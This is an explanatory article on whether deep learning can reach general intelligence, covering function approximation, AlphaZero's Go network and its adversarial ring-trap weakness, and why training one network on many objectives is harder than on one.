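# Can deep learning reach general intelligence, and why is one network for many objectives harder than one network for one function?

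## What does it mean for a neural network to approximate a function?

Deep learning builds computer programs from examples rather than hand-written rules. An engineer chooses a neural network, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the formula reproduces the examples. The method became the dominant approach to artificial intelligence in the 2010s and underlies today's systems for recognising images, playing board games and writing text and code. Researchers still dispute whether it can lead to general intelligence, which for now can mean the ability to handle the whole range of tasks that people can. One old doubt starts from the fact that a neural network approximates a mathematical function.

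A function is a rule that assigns exactly one output to every input. Squaring a number is a function, and so is labelling photos. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the labelling function maps each such list to a label such as "dog". A Go position is a list of 361 entries, one for each point of the board, and a function can map that list to a move. Squaring has a short formula, but nobody has a short formula for labelling photos. Instead, people start with many correctly labelled photos and look for a formula that comes close to the right answer on those photos and on others like them.

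### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights, or parameters. A common activation function is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Units side by side form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that without the activation function, any number of layers reduces to a single linear formula.

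*DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) defines training as finding the weights that minimise a loss over a set of examples. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are, for instance by the average squared difference between the output and the right answer. The usual way to lower it is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

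The examples come from a training distribution, which is a range of possible cases, some more frequent than others. Zhao separates the average loss on these examples from the average loss on new cases from the same distribution. The user cares about the second but can compute only the first directly. Generalisation is success on cases that were not among the examples.

### A worked example

Suppose the target function is x² for x between 0 and 1, and the network computes a·x + b·relu(x − 0.5), where a and b are adjustable weights. The two training examples are x = 0.5, with correct output 0.25, and x = 1, with correct output 1.

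Start with both weights at 0. Both outputs are then 0, and the loss is (0.25² + 1²)/2, or about 0.53. The slope of the loss is −1.125 with respect to a and −0.5 with respect to b, so raising either weight helps. A step of 0.4 times the slope gives a = 0.45 and b = 0.2, and the loss drops to 0.10. Within a few hundred more steps the weights settle at a = 0.5 and b = 1, where the loss is zero. The trained network is

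0.5x + relu(x − 0.5).

The network's graph is two straight pieces, with slope 0.5 up to x = 0.5 and slope 1.5 after it. The pieces touch the curve at 0, 0.5 and 1 and run slightly above it in between. At x = 0.75, which was not a training example, the output is 0.625 and the right answer is 0.5625, a gap of 0.0625, which is the largest anywhere between 0 and 1. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses the general rule that a straight piece of width h that meets a curve at both ends differs from it by at most h²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative. Here that limit is 0.25 × 2/8 = 0.0625, which matches the gap. The network therefore generalises well inside the training range, though not perfectly.

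At x = 3 the output is 1.5 + 2.5 = 4. The right answer is 9.

Adding more units does not fix this. With n equal straight pieces, each meeting the curve at both ends, the largest error inside the range is 1/(4n²), while the output at x = 3 is 5 − 2/n. With a thousand pieces, the largest error inside the range is a quarter of a millionth, and the output at x = 3 is 4.998. The examples do not determine the curve beyond x = 1, and the network continues its last straight piece there.

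Networks that start from random weights behave in much the same way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained relu networks on quadratics, cosines, square roots and other targets, then tested them beyond the training range. The outputs quickly became almost linear there, with a straight line accounting for more than 99 per cent of their variation along any outward direction. The networks did extend linear targets correctly, provided the training data covered every direction. A two-layer network whose activation function squares its input also extended a quadratic correctly, though a four-layer one did not. How well a network extrapolates therefore depends on how well its built-in shapes suit the target.

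The other remedy is to extend the training range. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of ten units on x² from −1 to 4, a range that includes x = 3, and its largest error over that range was 0.270. In another experiment they kept the network at twelve units and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of bends in use rose only from ten to twelve. Most of the gain came from better placement of the bends, which is the main benefit of extra data inside a range.

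It is easy to see where the range of the training data ends when there is one input, but much harder when there are 150,528, because a combination of familiar features may itself be missing from the data. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so a camel in a meadow lies outside the range. How often a case appears in the data also matters, because a network can have a low average loss and still be badly wrong on cases so rare that they barely affect the average.

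### The universal approximation theorem

The squaring network needed one bend to come within 0.0625 and would need more to come closer. Whether enough units can bring a network as close as desired to any function at all was an open question until the late 1980s. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, settled it for continuous functions, those without jumps. Let σ be any continuous activation function that tends to 1 for large positive inputs and to 0 for large negative ones. Take any continuous function f of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε greater than 0. Then there are a finite number n and a set of weights for which

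G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

differs from f(x) by less than ε at every point x of that region. G is a network with a single layer of n units between input and output.

In the same year, *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved a version of the theorem for any closed and bounded region and any activation function that rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, even if it jumps. It also proved a weaker result for practically every discontinuous function, that the inputs on which the network is noticeably wrong can have as small a total probability as we like. Relu doesn't meet either paper's conditions because it grows without limit. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) showed that, among reasonably well-behaved activation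 functions, the theorem holds for exactly those that are not polynomials, which includes relu.

For any given function and tolerance, the theorem guarantees a network that approximates the function within that tolerance, but it does not supply one network for all functions. Some early readers thought the theorem proved more than this. Levelt (1990) recalls an "immediate euphoria" in which the psychologist Jeffrey Elman described such networks as "effectively Turing machines", that is, as general-purpose computers. But the theorem concerns a fixed number of inputs in a bounded region, whereas a Turing machine accepts inputs of any length.

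The approximation theorem also doesn't limit the size of the network, which can be enormous. The simplest construction cuts the region into small cells and stores one value for each. For a function that changes no faster than its inputs, a tolerance of 0.1 takes about 10 cells with one input, 100 with two and ten billion with ten. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms", but later work found large classes of exceptions. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that for functions without too much rapid oscillation, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of units. Four times as many units therefore halve the typical error, and no grid of cells is needed. Depth can also reduce the number of units. Berzal reviews results on functions that a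 deep network can represent with exponentially fewer units than a shallow one. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) relates the size of the network to the length of the best procedure for computing the target function, which is modest for many useful functions.

Gradient descent may not find good weights even when they exist. When Rocha and colleagues trained networks on simple curves, every network's error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times that of the best possible network with the same number of pieces. Hornik and colleagues wrote in 1989 that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few units, or a target that the inputs do not determine.

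A network also needs enough examples to learn a function. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) studies how many sample values a learner needs to recover functions of d inputs that small ReLU networks represent extremely well. If the learner must be accurate at every point, the guaranteed error can shrink no faster than about N^(−1/d) with N samples. With ten inputs, halving the error then takes roughly a thousand times as much data. Reducing the root-mean-square error takes much less data. When d is large, the best guarantee for it improves at about 1/√N, so four times the data halves it. These limits are for the hardest functions in the class and apply to every method that learns from samples, so they are a poor reason to replace neural networks with another method that learns from the same data.

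Finally, the theorem covers only a bounded region. The squaring network is accurate to within 0.07 between 0 and 1, but it is wrong by 5 at x = 3.

So the theorem answers one possible objection to deep learning, that networks cannot represent the functions in question, but not the others. Even Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that artificial general intelligence is impossible, accept in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck".

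### Network, architecture and training algorithm

Arguments about whether deep learning is "general" often confuse networks, architectures, and training algorithms. A network, in the strict sense, is a formula with specific weights, such as 0.5x + relu(x − 0.5), and it computes one function. An architecture is the design without specific weights: the layers, their connections, and the shape of the inputs and outputs. It defines a family of functions. If the position of the bend is also adjustable, the squaring network's architecture includes −x + 2relu(x), which is the absolute value of x, but no curve with two bends. A training algorithm, such as gradient descent on a squared error, picks one member of the family, and it works on many architectures and many sets of examples.

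An architecture, a training algorithm or a trained network can be general while the other two are not. The universal approximation theorem is about architectures. As the number of units grows, the family of networks comes to include an approximation to every continuous function, though each trained network still computes only one function. Leshno and colleagues note that their paper "does not concern learning". A training algorithm can be general while the networks it produces are narrow, as when DeepMind's AlphaZero used one algorithm to produce separate networks for chess, shogi and Go.

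A general network can even be built without training. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) gives a recipe for turning essentially any digital circuit into a ReLU network that reproduces it exactly on a digital computer, at a size that grows with the circuit. The recipe extends to Turing machines that run for a limited time. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they read a program as part of their input and run it. A network with fixed weights computes a single function, but that function can therefore be general enough, in principle, to run any program that fits within the network's limits of time and memory. The result shows that such weights exist, but gives no reason to think that training would ever find them.

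Doubts about deep learning usually concern what training actually produces. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes modern machine learning as function approximation, observes that each new task brings a new target function defined without regard to the old one, and calls for a different design paradigm. In short, the case against deep learning as a route to general intelligence is that neural networks learn one function at a time, so general intelligence needs something else.

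## Why can a network trained to play Go not also recognise photos?

The usual example of a network that learned one function is a Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), experts in computer games had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away. Yet neither AlphaGo nor the stronger Go programs that followed it could recognise what was in a photo.

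AlphaZero, a successor from 2017, is the easiest of these programs to analyse. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists every input and output of its network.

### Inside the Go network

The input is a stack of 17 grids, each with 19 by 19 entries. Eight grids mark the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, with a 1 where there is a stone and a 0 elsewhere. Another eight do the same for the opponent's stones, and the last grid shows which colour is to move. That makes 19 × 19 × 17 = 6,137 numbers. The input includes earlier positions because Go forbids moves that repeat one, so the current position alone does not always determine which moves are legal.

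The network outputs a list p of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. It also outputs a number v, between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player to move.

AlphaZero chooses moves using a Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability in p. Each simulation in the search explores one possible continuation, favouring moves that look probable, lead to good estimates and have had few tries so far. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. The share of simulations that went to each move gives another list of probabilities, π, which is usually a better guide than p because the search looks ahead.

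Training began with random weights, and AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go against itself. Each position in those games came with the search's π and, once the game was over, with the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Gradient descent then lowered this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² measures the error in the predicted result. If the player to move went on to win (z = 1) and the network had output v = 0.2, the term equals 0.8² = 0.64, and reducing it means raising v.

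The term −π · log p measures how far the network's move probabilities (p) are from the search's (π). It multiplies each search probability by the natural logarithm of the network's probability, adds the results and changes the sign. If the search gives three moves 70, 20 and 10 per cent and the network gives them 50, 30 and 20, the term is 0.887. The lowest possible value is 0.802, when the network matches the search exactly. Gradient descent therefore trains the network to match its own search, and the improved network then makes the next search better.

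In the last term, θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant. This term keeps the weights from growing large, which makes the network less likely to fit chance details of particular games.

Predicting the result and imitating the search are different objectives, and the loss adds them with equal weight. Researchers call this kind of addition scalarisation. It causes little trouble here, presumably because both objectives depend on much the same facts, such as which groups of stones will survive. The network in KataGo, an open-source Go program built on the same plan, also predicts the opponent's next move and which player will own each point. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that these extra predictions serve only to speed up training. A Go network can therefore have several objectives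 and still be narrow, because all of them are about Go.

### The same network and a photo

A standard photo classifier has a similar overall plan, but almost every detail is different.

| | AlphaZero's Go network | Photo classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 19 × 19 × 17 = 6,137 numbers | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers |
| Meaning of the input | Stones in the last eight positions, colour to move | Brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel |
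| Output | 362 move probabilities and one estimated result | 1,000 class probabilities |
| Source of the right answers | Search and final results in self-play | People who labelled the photos |

The shape of the input is the easiest obstacle to remove. Both networks use convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the input. Such a layer accepts an input of any width and height, but the number of planes is fixed. The Go network takes 17 planes, while a colour photo has 3. The Go network's output layers also assume a board of 361 points. An engineer can change all of this in a few lines of code.

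The outputs are a bigger problem, because none of the 362 probabilities stands for a dog. They add up to 1 across the possible moves whatever the input is, so the network cannot indicate that the input is not a Go position.

The loss does not apply to photos either. A photo has no winner, so there is no z, and no legal moves to search, so there is no π. AlphaZero can work out who won a game by applying the rules, but it could not learn the word "dog" through self-play, because the word is a human convention.

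Training has also filled the middle layers with features that help with Go. One might detect that two groups connect, or that a group is about to run out of empty neighbours. A photo classifier instead needs features that detect edges, textures, fur and wheels. A Go network also has to react strongly to a change at one point, because one stone can decide whether a large group lives, but changing one pixel should almost never change the label of a photo. Wang and colleagues found an example of this sensitivity in KataGo when they compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring. The network's activity was similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels responded very differently.

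Finally, the Go network's training examples included no photos, so those examples determine its outputs on photos even less than the squaring network's examples determined the curve at x = 3.

A photo can still be converted into input the network accepts. Someone could shrink a picture of a dog to 19 by 19 points, turn the dark points into black stones and the light points into white ones, and copy the result into all eight time steps. The network would return 362 probabilities and an estimated result, perhaps 30 per cent for a point near the lower edge and 0.4 for the outcome. These numbers would still be about Go moves and the outcome of a game. The position would also be impossible in Go, because no group on a full board has an empty neighbour.

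A more serious attempt would replace the input layer with one for three colour planes and the output layers with one for 1,000 classes, then fine-tune the network on labelled photos with a classifier's loss. These changes would address the shape of the input, the meaning of the outputs, the training signal and the missing data. With enough photos, the result could be a good classifier, but most of its accuracy would come from training on the labelled photos. The Go weights would only be a starting point, and there is no strong reason to expect them to be much better than random ones.

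Fine-tuning would not produce a network that does both jobs either. It changes the middle layers, so the network would probably play Go badly if someone put the old input and output layers back. Freezing the middle layers would preserve the Go skill, but the new layers would then have to recognise dogs using features learned for playing Go.

A programmer could instead store a Go network and a photo network side by side, with a switch that sends boards to one and pictures to the other. This is formally a single function, and the universal approximation theorem does not rule it out. But the two networks share nothing, and every further task needs another network, dataset and choice of outputs. Training the same weights on both tasks is more interesting but harder, because a change that helps one task can harm the other.

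### What carried over from photos to Go

Although photo recognition and Go need different weights, they can use the same architecture. The Go networks from AlphaGo Zero onwards use residual blocks, which Kaiming He and colleagues designed for image recognition. A residual block computes a correction and adds it to its input, which makes it possible to train networks with dozens of layers. Silver and colleagues explain that convolutional layers suit Go because the rules, like the layer's weights, are the same everywhere on the board, and because captures depend on neighbouring points, which a small grid of weights can cover.

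In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained another photo-recognition design, the vision transformer, to play Go. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets information pass between any two of them. They trained a 16-layer version by self-play for 563 GPU-days. It was weaker than a convolutional network given the same amount of search, but they estimated that with a large amount of search it played at the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

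The training algorithm also worked across different games. Silver and colleagues applied AlphaZero to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same architecture and almost the same settings, but they trained a separate network for each game. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero lost none to the leading chess program Stockfish, won 90 against the shogi champion Elmo, and won 60 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

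AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game because it encoded the games differently. A chess move consists of the square a piece leaves and one of 73 ways to move it: 56 combinations of direction and distance, 8 knight's moves, and 9 ways for a pawn to become something other than a queen. The chess network's output is therefore an 8 × 8 × 73 stack with 4,672 entries. Shogi players can put captured pieces back on the board, and the shogi output is a 9 × 9 × 139 stack with 11,259 entries. The inputs differ too, with 119 planes for chess and 362 for shogi. AlphaZero's Go network cannot accept a chess position or a photo, even though the same algorithm produced an excellent chess player.

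The exact encoding made little difference to learning. When Silver and colleagues replaced the stacks for chess and shogi with plain lists of moves, the network trained slightly more slowly but reached almost the same strength. But people who knew the game still had to decide what each output would mean.

### What each redesign removed

DeepMind's Go programs became less specific to Go with each version. AlphaGo learned from human experts' games and then from self-play, and it used separate networks to propose moves and to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and combined the two networks into one. It beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

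AlphaGo Zero relied on the symmetry of Go, in which rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect play. Each position therefore supplied eight training examples, and the search randomly rotated or reflected a position before evaluating it with the network. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero dropped both techniques. It also estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in a draw. The only setting that differed between Go, chess and shogi was the amount of random noise used to make the program try new moves, which was scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

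AlphaZero's search still used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), no longer needed the rules to look ahead. Its network converts the input into a list of internal numbers and learns to predict how they change after each move, along with the quantities that matter for planning. MuZero was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new standard on Atari video games, where the input is an image of the screen. It could therefore take pictures as input, but it learned to choose joystick moves from them, not to name what they showed. It also still needed a game to practise on and a score to improve.

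The programs remained superhuman at Go even after their designers stopped giving them human games, the board's symmetries and the rules. This is good evidence that the training algorithm is general, but the trained networks were as narrow as before.

### Failures within Go

A Go network can also fail at Go. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary could query a copy of KataGo's network but not read its weights, and training it took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (search simulations) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

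The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

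KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with such rings. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 per cent of games. Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of this defence and two other defences.

| Defence | Share of games a new attack won | KataGo-style program's visits per move |
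|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same network, against a different trick | 91% | 512 |
| More practice positions, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer in place of convolutional layers | 78% | 65,536 |

The only attack in the table that doesn't use rings leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which the rule against repeated positions stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional layers might be to blame for the weakness, since they could learn a local test for whether a group is alive that fails on large groups. But the vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers, has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since a program that only plays itself may never explore the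 positions that would expose its mistakes, though they do not rule out a problem with deep learning more generally.

The defences stopped any fixed attack with little computation and made new attacks require more. One new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually protect the networks against new ones too. Still, beginners can learn to avoid the ring trap from a short explanation, while the networks needed many examples and then failed on variants that look almost the same to a person. Superhuman average play did not guarantee that the network had learned the idea of a ring.

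Shin Jin-seo's victory over KataGo in July 2026 is weaker evidence than it may seem. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin, the world's top-ranked player, as the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had beaten it years earlier. Shin won the match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, the handicap put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the second game, reports that KataGo could not compute during Shin's turns.

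The result still surprised many observers, because KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at the same handicap. Shin lost the first game even with the two extra stones, then won by avoiding fights and protecting his early lead. Pelrine had used the ring trap to beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

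## Why is it harder to train one network for many objectives than for one?

A Go network and a photo network joined by a switch compute a single function, which has a simple formula. It takes two inputs, the data x and a task label z, where z is 1 for Go and 0 for photos. Pad the Go position with zeros until it is as long as a photo, and make the output long enough for both the moves and the classes. If g is the Go function and h is the photo function in this padded form, the joint function is

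f(x, z) = z·g(x) + (1 − z)·h(x).

The universal approximation theorem applies to f as well as to g and h. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives its networks a task label of this kind and notes that an ordinary training algorithm could in principle solve the whole problem. Similarly, *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) treats a collection of games as one larger game whose state includes which game is being played.

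A single network can therefore represent many tasks, but it is difficult to train because gradient descent has to find weights that suit all of them, the network needs enough weights, and each task needs enough data.

### A two-task example

Suppose a network has one weight, t, and always outputs t. The right output is 1 for task A and −1 for task B, so the squared-error losses are (t − 1)² and (t + 1)². At t = 0 their slopes are −2 and +2, which cancel. Gradient descent on the sum stops there, with each loss at 1.

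Measuring B's errors in millimetres instead of centimetres would multiply B's loss by 100. The sum would then be lowest at t = −99/101, or about −0.98, where task B is almost perfect and task A is worse than before.

Next, the network receives a task signal s, which is 1 for A and −1 for B, and a second weight u, so its output is t + u·s. The losses become (t + u − 1)² and (t − u + 1)², and both are zero at t = 0 and u = 1. Gradient descent finds this solution easily. If both weights start at 0, the slopes for t still cancel, but raising u lowers both losses.

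| Network and losses | Weights after training | Loss on A | Loss on B (original units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, equal losses | t = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One weight, B's loss times 100 | t = −0.98 | 3.92 | 0.0004 |
| Task signal and second weight | t = 0, u = 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the task signal, multiplying B's loss by 100 no longer changes where training ends, but it slows training because the steps must be small enough to remain stable on the steeper loss. A step of 0.0025 times the slope solves B immediately, but the error on A shrinks by only 1 per cent per step and takes about 230 steps to fall by 90 per cent.

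### Separate tasks and competing objectives

The task signal helped because A and B are separate tasks, as in multi-task learning, so the network could produce a different output for each. In a multi-objective problem, several objectives apply to the same output. For example, someone may want a summary to be both short and complete. Past a certain point, making the summary more complete also makes it longer, and a task signal can't help because there is only one summary.

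The best available compromises form the Pareto front, the set of solutions where any improvement on one objective makes another worse. If both losses in the example depend on the same output t, every value from −1 to 1 is on the front. The value t = 2 is not on it, because moving to t = 1 reduces both losses, from 1 and 9 to 0 and 4.

Scalarisation picks a compromise between losses by multiplying each one by a coefficient and adding the results. For example, minimising c(t − 1)² + (1 − c)(t + 1)² gives t = 2c − 1, so t is 0 when c = 0.5 and 0.8 when c = 0.9. Someone has to choose c, and training can't determine which value is right.

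Separate tasks also have a Pareto front when the network is too small. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) analysed networks without activation functions in which k tasks share a layer of q units. When q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest possible training loss at once, so the front shrinks to a single point. They note that the same holds for ordinary networks that are wide enough. When q is less than k, improving one task can mean losing accuracy on another. A larger network can therefore remove a trade-off between separate tasks, but not one between objectives that require opposite changes to the same output, such as making a summary both longer and shorter.

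### Gradient conflict

Each task's gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the network. Yu and colleagues call two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which means their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is negative. A small gradient descent step on one task then raises the other task's loss.

Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause trouble when one is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the step improve that gradient's task less, and damage the other task more, than the slopes suggest. They do not think conflict is harmful by itself, since a small enough step along the combined gradient still lowers the total loss.

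Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If g₁ and g₂ conflict, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

which is at right angles to g₂, and changes g₂ in the same way using the original g₁. Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 4), whose inner product is −3. Their plain sum is (−2, 4), and a step based on it raises the loss on task 1, because its inner product with g₁ is −2. PCGrad changes the gradients to (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 4). Their sum, (0.64, 4.48), has a positive inner product with both original gradients, so a small step lowers both losses.

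Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a door or pressing a button. With PCGrad, one network learned all ten tasks in the smaller version and about 70 per cent of the fifty in the larger one. With ordinary joint training, one network learned fewer than half the tasks in each version. Separate networks eventually did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the fifty. On an image collection split into 20 classification tasks, one shared network trained with PCGrad was right 71 per cent of the time, against 67.7 per cent for separate networks.

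But PCGrad can't remove a real trade-off. In the one-weight example, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions everywhere between −1 and 1, so the projection reduces both to zero. If training starts at t = 0.5, PCGrad stays there, whereas plain gradient descent moves to 0. Both points are on the Pareto front. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex (bowl-shaped) losses, PCGrad reaches either the lowest total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They add that this second outcome is unlikely in practice, because each step uses a noisy estimate of the gradients.

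### Unequal scales

A problem like the hundredfold loss in the example also arises in reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and receives rewards for good results. Hessel and colleagues trained one network on 57 Atari games, whose scores differ enormously. Games with large or frequent rewards produce large weight changes and dominate training. Nobody can set the scale in advance, because rewards grow as the network gets better at a game.

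A common workaround was to clip every reward to a small range, but this changes the objective. If all rewards are positive, the network learns to collect them often, even when fewer, larger rewards would give a higher score.

Hessel and colleagues instead used PopArt, which tracks the average μ and standard deviation σ of the total reward G in each game and trains the network to predict (G − μ)/σ. A total of 7,000 in a game with an average of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 2,000 becomes 1, and so does a total of 7 in a game with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that the network's predictions stay the same when converted back to the game's points.

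Scores are on a scale where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is a human player. With clipped rewards, PopArt raised the median score across games from 59.7 to 110.7 per cent. With the original rewards, it raised the median from 0.3 to 107.0 per cent, so without PopArt's rescaling the network had learned almost nothing in at least half the games. The part of the network that chose the moves received no task label, so it had to identify the game from the screen.

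### Do the special methods help?

PCGrad is one of several methods that alter or reweight each task's gradient during training. Two groups tested such methods against ordinary scalarisation in 2022, and both found little or no benefit.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared these methods with the plain sum of the losses on three image datasets and on Meta-World. No special method was consistently better than the plain sum. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the plain sum had done badly in Yu and colleagues' robot experiments because those experiments didn't put the rewards on a common scale. When Kurin and colleagues rescaled the rewards and added other standard ways to stabilise training, the plain sum matched PCGrad on the ten tasks. On the fifty tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference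 was not statistically significant, and one run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum. On a face dataset with 40 attributes to recognise, PCGrad was roughly 35 times slower because it computes a separate gradient for every attribute.

Kurin and colleagues also removed all regularisation, the techniques that keep a network from fitting chance details of its training examples. Training on the plain sum then quickly brought each task's training loss close to its minimum, so gradient conflict was not preventing the network from learning the tasks. The problem was overfitting, which most of the special methods delayed much as ordinary regularisation does. They suggest that this partly explains the earlier gains.

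Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained networks to translate English into French and Chinese. They varied French's share of the examples from 10 to 90 per cent, which has the same effect as changing its coefficient, and plotted the results as a Pareto front. The results of every special method they tried fell on that front, so a suitable mix of examples would have done as well. They also found that changing which few learning rates (step sizes) they tried affected the results six to seven times as much as changing the random starting point. A new method can therefore look better simply because researchers tuned the old one less.

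One theoretical objection to relying on scalarisation is that it generally cannot reach every point on the Pareto front when a network is too small for its tasks. Hu and colleagues proved this, although Xin and colleagues cite a theorem that, for convex losses, each point can be reached with some set of coefficients. Suppose a network that is too small could reach only three pairs of losses: (0, 4), (4, 0) and (2.5, 2.5). Neither lopsided pair beats the balanced one on both tasks, so the balanced pair is on the Pareto front. But with coefficients that add up to 1, the balanced pair always scores 2.5, while the better lopsided pair scores at most 2, so scalarisation never selects the balanced pair. In experiments on real data, Hu and colleagues found that special methods could reach balanced solutions that scalarisation missed.

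The special methods may therefore be useful when the network must stay small. When it can grow, adding weights seems to be a better use of compute. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, one method that needs separate gradients cut training speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A network with four times as many layers still ran at 5.5 steps per second, and larger networks did better at any chosen balance between French and Chinese.

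In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) also compared a plain network with three architectures designed for many tasks. When widened to have as many weights as each of them, the plain network matched or beat them on Meta-World. Most of the benefit came from enlarging the critic, the part that estimates future reward, while shrinking the part that chooses actions did little harm. They explain that the critic needs more capacity because it has to estimate future reward across many different tasks.

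### Limited capacity and uneven data

In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) measured how a network's size changes the effect of training it on other tasks. They trained networks to translate English into Spanish and other languages at the same time, with 15.2 million sentence pairs for Spanish. When Spanish made up a fifth of the data, networks with 11 million and 44 million weights were much worse at Spanish than networks of the same size trained on Spanish alone. At 176 million weights the harm disappeared, and at about 705 million, training on the other languages clearly improved the Spanish translations.

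Unequal amounts of data per task also make training harder. Shaham and colleagues had 40.9 million sentence pairs for French and only 156,000 for Gujarati. If training draws examples in proportion to the data, French appears 262 times as often as Gujarati, so Gujarati barely affects the total loss. The usual correction is to raise each language's share to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature. The ratio falls to about 16 to 1 with T = 2, and to about 3 to 1 with T = 5, which was the common choice.

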